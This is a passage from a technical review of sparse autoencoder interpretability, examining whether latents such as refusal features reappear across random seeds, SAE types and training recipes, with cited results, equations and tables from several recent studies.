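It is hard to test whether better training removes the disagreement, because "better" can't simply mean that the SAEs give more similar results. Training loss is a poor measure too, because some SAEs reconstruct well but recover few true features. Researchers could instead measure how many planted features an SAE recovers from synthetic data, or how well its latents' effects on the model's output match their supposed meanings. If SAEs that improved on these measures also gave more consistent results about which latent controls refusal, that would support the recovery view considerably. If SAEs that scored equally well still gave different results, the decomposition view would explain this better.

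How useful the sparse basis is depends on the task. For refusal, a dense direction is easy to compute because anyone can write a hundred harmful requests, so an SAE has to outperform that direction to be worth using. There are no examples to average for a form of deception that nobody has yet described, so an SAE might help to find it, even if a second SAE would have divided the same activations differently.

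## Whether the same features return when only the random seed changes

If the recovery view is right, a well-trained SAE will find the same latents wherever its training starts. Researchers can test this by training the same SAE twice with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial encoder and decoder weights and, in some studies, the order of the training data. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between the two dictionaries comes from chance.

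### Matching latents between two dictionaries

Latent 500 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 500 in another, because shuffling an SAE's latents does not change what it computes. Researchers therefore have to decide which latents correspond before they can count how many came back. The simplest method takes each latent in the first dictionary, finds the latent in the second whose decoder vector has the highest cosine with it, and counts a match if that cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. Several latents can then end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment prevents this by looking for the pairing $\pi$ of the two dictionaries with the highest total similarity, which a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm can find:

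$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} \cos\left(d_i^{(1)},\, d_{\pi(i)}^{(2)}\right)$$

The two methods give almost the same answer in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the first with the second, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%.

Paulo and Belrose assign each latent a partner from the other seed twice, once using decoder vectors and once using encoder vectors. They count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. That threshold is fairly loose. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so if an activation lies along one latent's vector, projecting out the partner's vector still leaves 71% of the activation's length.

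Some similarity also arises by chance, since every latent has a nearest neighbour among thousands of others. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each stability score with that of a random dictionary. When little computing power was used, training could look finished judging by reconstruction while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level.

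Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope family started from the same random seed. The shared seed can make these SAEs agree more than they otherwise would, so finding a refusal latent in several of them doesn't show that it would return with a different seed.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose first published their results in January 2025. Their main experiment used TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Two SAEs trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order shared 42% of their latents. As already mentioned, the figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The matched pairs fell into two groups, one with high cosine similarity and one with low, so the exact threshold has little effect on the result.

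Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and responded to single characters inside longer words.

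Width made a large difference in other experiments too. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents had a match under a second seed in a dictionary of 512 latents, compared with 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768. The larger dictionary also had twice as many latents active at once.

### Ninety-six dictionaries of the same layer

A comparison of two SAEs can't distinguish a latent that nearly always appears from one that appears half the time. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs to find out. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and learned from the same billion activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order. They took one SAE as the anchor and calculated, for each of its latents, the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a close match:

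$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)},\, d_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7 \right\}$$

The paper calls a latent stable if its estimated reappearance probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average probability was about 0.75. In the paper's comparison of SAE types, 52% of the latents in this set-up were stable and 10% were unstable, but elsewhere it gives 45% and 8% for the same model, layer and width.

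More training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. This counts against the strongest form of the recovery view, at least for TopK SAEs. The stable latents seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned, because almost no latents were stable when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of the latents could still score well on the random model, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a latent will return.

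Unstable latents tend to detect spelling patterns, such as words beginning with "Tor", while stable latents more often detect phrases, grammatical roles and topics. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable latents. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group contributes to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so removing equal numbers would bias the comparison against them. The researchers therefore compared masking $N$ stable latents with masking $4N$ unstable ones, drawing each set at random ten times. They also repeated the test after rescaling the masked reconstruction to its original length, in case the effect came only from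 shrinking the activation.

Removing unstable latents barely lowered explained variance and only modestly worsened next-token loss, while removing a quarter as many stable latents worsened both much more. Based on average activation frequencies, the unstable set would be active more often in total than the stable set, so rarity alone does not explain the difference.

### Subspaces that return when latents do not

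An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of many ways to divide up a region that every SAE finds. To decide between these, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces that the unstable latents span. They took the $r$ main directions of the unstable decoder vectors in one SAE, $a$, as the columns of a matrix $V_a$, and measured how much of the unstable decoder vectors $X_s$ of another SAE, $s$, lies in the space those directions span:

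$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\|V_a V_a^\top X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

The directions from one sparse autoencoder (SAE) described the unstable latents of a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder vectors in one SAE also worked about equally well on another.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that SAEs trained from different seeds can fail to identify the same individual features even when those features are real. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 nearly every time. They also found the plane, but latents for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this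 way.

For a safety claim, this means that a statement about a subspace can survive a change of seed when a statement about a latent does not. Suppose the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning a plane on which refusal depends, and a second SAE finds the same plane with its axes rotated by $R$. Projecting out the plane removes the same part of the activation in both cases, since the rotation cancels:

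$$(VR)(VR)^\top = V R R^\top V^\top = V V^\top$$

Dictionaries A and B are a case of this, since both span the same plane but only A has a single refusal latent.

A claim about a subspace is more robust but less specific. Removing the whole plane in that example also deletes the second coordinate, which refusal does not depend on. The plane also doesn't specify which direction to steer along. The problem grows with the size of the subspace, and Gerasimov and colleagues found a large one. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents fill 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. Projecting out 450 dimensions would probably stop a model from doing most things, including refusing. A useful safety finding would need a much smaller subspace and a control that removes a random subspace of the same size.

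### Different latents with the same effect

The tests so far compare vectors, or the contribution of many latents to prediction in general. A causal finding needs a different comparison, in which the researcher repeats the intervention with each new dictionary. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did this with ten autoencoders, although on an image classifier. The classifier sorts pictures into ten classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. Flovik trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the 512 numbers that feed its final layer, and for each class picked the latent with the strongest average activation. The intervention then weakens the final layer's weights $w_{ij}$ in proportion to that latent's decoder vector:

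$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\, 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

Here $c_j$ is the $j$-th entry of the decoder vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. As $\alpha$ rises, the classifier still recognises churches at first, but then its accuracy on them drops sharply.

The ten autoencoders had different seeds and were trained on the data in different orders. They learned visibly different sets of latents, but their curves of accuracy against $\alpha$ were nearly identical, and the same classes were hardest to suppress. When Flovik retrained the classifier instead, the hardest classes to suppress changed. The result therefore depended much more on the classifier than on the autoencoder's seed.

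This is encouraging for safety work because Flovik searched for a church latent separately in each autoencoder, as a researcher could do for refusal. The first autoencoder's church latent therefore did not need a close match in the second. But the conditions were favourable. Each class had labelled examples and usually one dominant latent, and the intervention acted on the last layer, where no later layer could compensate. Refusal in a language model may meet none of these conditions except having labelled examples.

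*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples of language model activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million activations, and 29% after 50 million. Yet scores stayed similar on a test that removes the latents associated with one class of text and checks that a classifier loses that class and keeps the others. Scores varied much more on a test of removing knowledge of a subject. The SAEs differed in the amount of training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed, but it does show that SAEs with few latents in common can score similarly on an intervention, depending on which intervention is used.

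### SAE types and pooled dictionaries

Researchers have also looked for ways to make the latents themselves more reproducible. The type of SAE is one. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. They suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off makes it easier for training to settle on different solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same order on GPT-2:

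| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

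HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. The trade-off between stability and reconstruction that Gerasimov and colleagues describe probably does not fully explain the differences in stability, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents reconstructs about as well as the TopK SAE with 32 and still has far fewer unstable latents. A latent can be stable without affecting the model's behavior, so the table does not show which SAE types are best for causal work.

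Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report the opposite order. On Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent of seven types, and paired TopK latents had an average cosine of about 0.80. Differences in method explain some of the conflict. Song and colleagues gave each type the settings that made it most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose controlled for sparsity. Song and colleagues also averaged over all latents, and the many rarely active latents in their ReLU SAEs lowered the ReLU average. TopK SAEs can evidently be fairly consistent with the right settings, but a downloaded one may not have been trained with them.

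In their experiments with synthetic data, SAEs with twice as many latents as there were true features matched those features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. Each SAE had several good candidates for the same feature, and different runs kept different ones. Disagreement between seeds therefore does not by itself show that either SAE failed to recover the true features.

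Changing the training loss can also help more features return across seeds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs on a 70-million-parameter model. The share of working latents that returned across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering with a latent produced the expected concept in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. But the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents working, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE of that smaller size would learn much the same ones. The 13.0% figure also excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents because they had no valid explanation. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8%.

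A third approach combines several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. The method needed only a modest number of source SAEs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee had earlier combined SAEs trained with different seeds, but they did not remove duplicates or select for stability.

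The pooled dictionary did slightly better than a standard one on two tests of whether its latents are interpretable, and slightly worse on two that ablate latents. On the ablation test that targets one class of text, it scored 0.090, compared with 0.107 for the standard dictionary. Pooling also multiplies the compute needed for training, as Barez and colleagues point out. Another drawback for safety work is that it deliberately leaves out the latents that rarely return.

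### Rare safety concepts

Losing unstable latents could still matter even though masking them has so little effect, because the masking test measures the average effect over ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 3, a very large increase. The average loss would rise by only 0.00003. A latent that controlled how a model responds to one unusual kind of dangerous request could have an equally small average effect. GPT-2 is also not a chat model and has no trained refusal behaviour to lose.

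Rare latents are the least likely to return. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, latents active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents. Their synthetic experiments suggest that this happens because SAEs learn disproportionately few latents for rare concepts. The number of latents for a group of concepts grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34, so a group ten times rarer would get about 22 times fewer latents. Song and colleagues warn that judging SAEs by consistency could lead researchers to overlook rare features that matter.

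This danger is easy to overstate, though. Even quite rare latents, active between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.84. Refusals are uncommon in web text, but a latent for harmful requests might also be active on ordinary writing about crime or weapons, which could make it frequent enough to return. Most of the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues describe detect fragments of words, and their results don't suggest that latents for safety concepts are especially likely to be unstable.

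Only a direct test could settle this. It would involve training several SAEs on the same chat model from different seeds, searching each for refusal latents by the same rule, and comparing how often the model refuses after those latents are ablated. Nobody seems to have published such a test for refusal, and there is probably none for deception either. Until recently, it was also an open question whether refusal varies between training runs of the language model itself. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier work had compared refusal within one model or between different models, but never between training runs that used the same data recipe.

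A partial check doesn't require retraining every SAE. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a study of a model that handles images and text, retrained SAEs with a new seed only at the eight layers that contained its most important latents. The ten latents it reports had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with their counterparts, compared with 0.93 for the whole dictionary. Over 99.5% of latents kept the same index in both runs, which suggests that the runs started from a common dictionary. That would make this an easier test than training from scratch. A study of refusal could report these similarities for its own latents, along with the effect of ablating each counterpart.

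## Whether activation function and training recipe change a feature's causal role

Two downloaded SAE families may differ in almost every training choice, not just the seed. To check a refusal latent from Gemma Scope in another family, a researcher must first decide which latent in the second dictionary corresponds to it. Cho and colleagues (July 2026) avoid this problem by studying latents that respond to a single word. Their paper is the most direct test yet of whether a latent keeps its causal role when the SAE family changes.

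### Matching latents by a single word

If two dictionaries each have a latent for the word "Manhattan", the two correspond exactly, so no cosine threshold is needed to match them. Refusal latents are harder to match because two of them may respond to overlapping sets of harmful requests, and there is no standard outside the dictionaries for which requests each should cover.

Cho and colleagues first searched records of what activates each latent for single-token latents. A latent qualified if its second-strongest activation was at least 30% below its strongest and if one complete word, with its variants, accounted for at least 60% of its top 20 activations. Such latents were 46 times more common in Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-9B than in Llama Scope on Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama Scope's SAEs were trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU, which changes the activation strengths and can hide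 these latents from the search.

For the ablation experiments the researchers therefore used decoder vectors. They compared each one with the model's embedding of every token, the vector that the model starts from when it reads that token. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the latent's highest and second-highest cosines, the gap is

$$g = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{c_1}$$

A latent qualified if $c_1$ was above 0.2 and $g$ was in the top 1% for its layer. This method found single-token latents in both families. They make up about 0.55% of the dictionary in Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-9B and 0.27% in Llama Scope on Llama-3.1-8B. The top-1% rule limits how far apart the two shares can be, but all 2,872 Llama latents activated on their word in a sample of text. A search for refusal latents that relies on activation strengths could miss refusal latents in the same way.

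### Necessity, anchoring and recovery

The researchers ran each model on 4,096 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long. They ablated each chosen latent wherever it was active and averaged the effect over those positions. As controls, they ablated random latents of similar average strength from the same SAE, excluding single-token latents, and measured the effect on the same word at the same positions.

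Necessity is the change in the word's logit at the model's final output. A layer passes the test if its single-token latents lower their words' logits significantly more than the controls do, after correcting for 208 such tests.

The other two measures use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model ended there, and so shows which words that layer already favours. A layer anchors a later layer if ablating its single-token latents significantly changes the later layer's logit-lens reading for their words. Recovery is the share of latents whose word keeps roughly its place in the logit-lens ranking at the layer of the ablation itself. With $r$ as the word's rank, the condition is

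$$r_{\text{ablated}} \le 2\, r_{\text{clean}}$$

with a floor of 5, so that small shifts near the top of the ranking do not count as damage.

Cho and colleagues interpret high recovery as local redundancy: the rest of the activation still points to the word after the latent is ablated. The name "recovery" is a little misleading, because the model cannot repair anything between the ablation and the reading. A latent that never mattered also scores as recovered, as at least 99.96% of the controls did. High recovery therefore suggests redundancy only if the latent also passes the necessity test.

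### Results for seven combinations of model and SAE

The 178 layers that passed the test of necessity are spread unevenly over the seven combinations:

| Model and SAE | Layers passing necessity | Median logit change | Layers anchoring a later one | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
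| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

Llama Scope stands out on recovery and anchoring. Its recovery is 96–98%, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma-2 models, and only about a third of its layers anchor a later one. Small samples do not seem to explain the weak anchoring, since nearly every layer anchored a later one in the BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-3-1B, with as few as 25 latents in a layer.

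Cho and colleagues conclude that Gemma Scope and BatchTopK latents are causally anchored while Llama Scope latents are locally redundant. The median logit changes make this harder to accept, because the Llama Scope latents have by far the largest effect on the output. On Llama-3.1-8B, ablating a typical Llama Scope latent lowers its word's logit by 0.37, which cuts the word's odds by about 31%. Ablating a typical Gemma Scope latent on Gemma-2-2B cuts its word's odds by about 0.2%. Some of the Llama Scope effect is due to direction alone. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, single-token latents lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, but other latents with the most similar directions available still lowered it by 1.32.

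The two Llama Scope rows also differ from each other by a factor of about 120 in median logit change, although they share an SAE family. This suggests that the base model affects the result, and the main weakness of the comparison between families is that their base models differ. The paper's abstract describes the contrast as "on the same base model", but the full-depth Llama Scope results come only from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the Gemma Scope results only from Gemma models. The tokenizer, training text and width differ as well. No statistical test on these rows can separate the effect of the SAE from that of the model.

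Gemma-3-1B is the one exception within Gemma Scope, with a recovery of 91%. Its latents passed the necessity test in only 9 of 26 layers, so many of them may score as recovered because they had little effect to begin with.

### Two comparisons within one model

The argument about SAE families therefore depends on two comparisons that hold the base model fixed. In the first, Cho and colleagues took words for which both Gemma Scope and the BatchTopK SAEs had a latent at the same layer. This gave 627 matched pairs, 473 from Gemma-2-2B and 154 from Gemma-3-1B. In the second, they compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from one community source, all of width 18,432 and trained on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. This gave 142 matched pairs.

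| Measure | Result in the 627 pairs | Result in the 142 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of later layers | BatchTopK 15,537; Gemma Scope 8,554 | not compared |
| Average fall in the word's rank | BatchTopK 278 places; Gemma Scope 196 | TopK 200 places; JumpReLU 311 |
| Recovery | BatchTopK 67.5%; Gemma Scope 65.6% | not compared |

Ablating a BatchTopK latent disrupts later layers much more than ablating the Gemma Scope latent for the same word. It also lowers the word's rank further, although this difference is statistically small and comes mainly from the first 19 layers. Recovery, one of the two measures on which Llama Scope stood out, does not differ significantly between these two families for the same model and word ($p = 0.41$).

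Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so the 627 pairs seem to show that a TopK-like rule produces more damaging latents than JumpReLU. In the 142 pairs, however, JumpReLU latents do more damage than TopK latents ($p = 0.036$). Cho and colleagues reason that if the activation function were responsible for the differences between families, its effect should not change sign when they isolate it. They conclude that the activation function alone does not explain the differences and that the training recipe is the remaining candidate.

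### How well the evidence supports the recipe

The change of sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two comparisons differ in other ways besides how well they isolate the activation function. BatchTopK and TopK are different rules, and at inference a BatchTopK SAE works like a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold. The 142 pairs also come from a single early layer, the only layer of Gemma-2-2B where the BatchTopK SAE failed the necessity test. The BatchTopK dictionaries in the larger comparison are twice as wide as Gemma Scope's.

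The sign also depends on how the effect of ablation is measured. In a separate experiment on the same community SAEs, Cho and colleagues measured changes in logit instead of rank. Ablating a latent lowered its word's logit by an average of 0.152 in a TopK SAE with 25 active latents and 0.039 in a JumpReLU SAE with 26. With about 100 active latents, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.036 for TopK and 0.043 for JumpReLU. At high sparsity, TopK latents therefore appear more important than JumpReLU latents by logit, which agrees with the 627 pairs, but less important by rank. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the rank comparison pools several sparsity levels, but they greatly weaken the argument from opposite signs.

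Rank and logit can disagree because a word's rank also depends on the logits of other words. A word with a large lead can lose much of its logit and stay in first place, while a word far down the list, where thousands of others have almost the same score, can fall hundreds of places after a tiny change. Both measures are valid, but a study that reports only rank can reach a different conclusion about which SAE has the more important latents than a study that reports only logits.

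A comparison of two JumpReLU SAEs gives better evidence that the training recipe matters. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the median damage from ablation was 0.51 for Gemma Scope and 2.06 for the community SAE on a base-2 logarithmic scale, or factors of about 1.4 and 4.2. The two SAEs share a base model, layer and activation function, and their widths are close. Cho and colleagues suggest that Gemma Scope's unit-length decoder vectors make each ablation smaller. This is possible, but ablation removes the feature's activation times its decoder vector, so a shorter vector makes the ablation smaller only if training does not raise the activation to compensate.

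"Recipe" also covers all the remaining factors, including the training text, the amount of training, the treatment of decoder lengths and any conversion after training. The paper states that these vary together in its comparisons. Ruling out the activation function as the whole explanation also doesn't show that it has no effect, because its effect might depend on these other factors.

Cho and colleagues counted single-token latents in SAEs that another team trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with several activation functions at the same width. The share of single-token latents was between 0.92% and 0.99% for ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. It looks feasible to ablate matched latents from these SAEs at equal L0, which would show much more directly whether the activation function changes a latent's causal role.

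### From single words to refusal

This study does not test refusal or deception. Cho and colleagues argue that if causal roles differ even in the simplest case, where matching is exact, more complex latents "plausibly inherit at least this much instability". They call this a scope argument, not a demonstrated bound.

Comparing refusal latents adds the uncertainty of matching to whatever differences the SAEs produce, so the argument has some force. But simple latents are not always the stable ones in their own data. They called a matched pair convergent if the latents in both SAEs anchored the same number of later layers, within two. In Gemma-2-2B, 93% of pairs for code and mathematics terms were convergent, 48% for ordinary content words, and 29% for function words. A latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered its token's logit by 0.38 in Gemma Scope and by 2.72 in the BatchTopK SAE at the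 same layer.

Cho and colleagues suggest that function words are so frequent that several latents share them, and that how they are split among latents varies between SAEs. If so, the stability of a refusal latent depends less on how complex refusal is than on whether an SAE represents it with one latent or many. An SAE might use many because harmful requests cover many topics, or one because a chat model's refusals are distinctive.

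The outcome also differs, because a word's logit falls by degrees, whereas a model either refuses a request or complies. Two dictionaries whose latents differ sevenfold in effect could both end refusal or both fail to, while a small difference could change the outcome for a request near the boundary between refusal and compliance. The single-word results are a good reason to repeat a refusal ablation in a second dictionary family, but they give no estimate of how often the result would change.

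### A conclusion that held while its latents changed

Some findings are about which kinds of latents change and do not depend on any single latent. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model before and after training that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. They trained one TopK SAE on activations from all stages of this training, so each latent had the same decoder vector throughout. Latents for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the marks around an answer, became stronger, while latents for the content of the problem became weaker.

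The researchers then steered the original model with the strengthened latents. When only correct answers inside the prescribed marks counted, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. When formatting didn't matter, the score rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, so steering mostly helped the model present answers it could already find.

To check whether this depended on the type of SAE, Du and colleagues trained five types on the same activations: TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU and JumpReLU. The overall pattern of formatting up and content down appeared in all five, but the individual latents carried over much less well. Among TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the decoder vectors of the most strengthened latents had a best cosine of about 0.30 with one another. Random vectors had 0.05, and studies of random seeds count 0.7 as a match. If two vectors have a cosine of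 0.30, projecting out one would leave 95% of the length of an activation lying along the other.

The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs agreed closely with each other (0.81), but hardly better than chance with the other three. This is weak evidence about activation functions, because the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had an L0 above 5,000, while the TopK SAE had 32 active latents. Dictionaries that differ so much in sparsity would probably disagree whatever activation function they used. Du and colleagues therefore limit their claims about particular latents to the three sparse types. The comparison also has no second TopK SAE trained with a different seed, so it can't show how much of the disagreement arises by chance, and TopK may be especially sensitive to the seed.

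The descriptive finding about which latents had strengthened held across the five types of SAE. The steering and ablation experiments used only the TopK dictionary, so the causal part of the conclusion still rests on one type.

Overall counts of influential latents can also be stable. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) used gradients to estimate how strongly each latent affects a model's output. For TopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs, a dictionary 16 times as wide contained only 1.3 to 1.6 times as many latents with a substantial effect. Similar counts do not mean that the same concepts matter in each dictionary, and a refusal finding needs to identify the latents involved.

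### Latents that drop out when a request is reworded

An activation function can also change a causal result by determining when a latent is active, since ablating an inactive latent does nothing. If a refusal latent is active on only one of two wordings of a harmful request, a researcher will find that it matters only for that wording, even if the model refuses both for the same reason.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in TopK SAEs. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active when someone rewrites the text without changing its meaning:

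$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\, f_i(x) > 0}\; \Pr_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\left[f_i(x') > 0\right]$$

Here $\text{Para}(x)$ is a set of paraphrases of $x$. On layer 8 of GPT-2, common latents nearly always stayed active. Latents active on 0.5% to 5% of samples had a sensitivity of 0.65 in an SAE with 3,072 latents and $k = 32$, and 0.585 in one with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$.

To find out whether width or $k$ was responsible, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$. Width made almost no difference. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of these rarer latents from 0.645 to 0.497, even though it improved reconstruction. This result does not fit easily with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

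The cause seems to be competition at the cut-off. With a large $k$, the last latents to qualify have scores very close to those that just miss. In one example, a latent took the last of 128 places with a score only 0.022 above the cut-off. When the sentence was paraphrased, the latent fell to 155th and became inactive. Across the SAE, latents nearest the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. Adding a training term that keeps a text's active latents scoring above competing latents on its paraphrases raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts, with almost no loss of reconstruction. The term helped only slightly on a Qwen model and not at all on Gemma-2-9B.

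Suppose a refusal latent has a sensitivity of 0.585, and ablating it ends refusal whenever it is active. A researcher who tested only prompts that activate the latent would report that ablation always works. On rewordings of those prompts, ablation would work only 58.5% of the time, because the latent would be inactive on the rest. Projecting out the latent's direction would not fail for this reason, because it does not require the latent to be active.

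JumpReLU removes the competition between latents, since each has its own threshold, but a small change in wording can still push a latent below its threshold. Huang and colleagues studied only TopK, so their results do not show that another activation function would do better. They also measured sensitivity on one averaged activation per text, not token by token, and left out latents active on less than 0.5% of samples, a group that may include many latents for specific dangers. They did not test whether a more stable latent has a more stable causal effect.

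### Steering with five types of SAE

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, come closest to varying the activation function while holding the recipe fixed. They trained 90 SAEs of the same width on the same text, for about 500 million tokens each. The SAEs span three base models, six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820, and five types: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated. A Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength.

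For each SAE they steered with 100 latents and had a language model judge whether the output expressed the latent's concept, stayed on the topic of the instruction and read fluently. Each of the three marks runs from 0 to 2. The steering score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any one gives a total of zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

With no selection among the 100 latents, every type scored poorly, between 0.11 and 0.20 on average. The researchers then tried two rules for choosing latents. One takes those that most raise the probability of the words their decoder vectors point to (the output score). The other, their own, takes those that most change the model's confidence in its next token. The type with the highest average score depended on both the model and the rule:

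| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU and TopK, 0.142 | TopK, 0.310 | BatchTopK, 0.516 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | BatchTopK, 0.194 | JumpReLU, 0.400 | BatchTopK, 0.464 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TopK, 0.174 | Gated, 0.389 | ReLU, 0.393 |

On Gemma-2-9B, Gated SAEs came first under one rule for picking latents and last under the other, where they scored 0.143. BatchTopK's score is uncertain because the paper gives 0.353 in one chart and 0.424 in another, and the higher figure would put it ahead of ReLU. Wang and colleagues call BatchTopK the most reliable type overall, but how the latents are picked seems to matter at least as much as the type of SAE. Their rule also tries several subsets and keeps the best for each SAE, which must account for some of the rule's advantage.

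These scores also do not isolate the effect of the activation function, because each SAE is tested on descriptions of its own latents. One SAE may have to steer towards "energy" and another towards the notation of a particular branch of mathematics. Most of the published examples are technical terms, and none concerns refusal. Testing every SAE on refusal would make the comparison fairer because they would all have the same target.

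Across the same 90 SAEs, those whose latents had more accurate descriptions tended to steer better, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.30. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the densest. It was positive for four of the types and slightly but not significantly negative for Gated SAEs. When Wang and colleagues steered only with the 10% of latents with the most accurate descriptions, the average score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and by 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B. A researcher who picks a refusal latent because its description mentions refusal still has to test whether it affects the model's behavior, and repeat the test for each SAE.

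## How the chosen level of sparsity mixes concepts together

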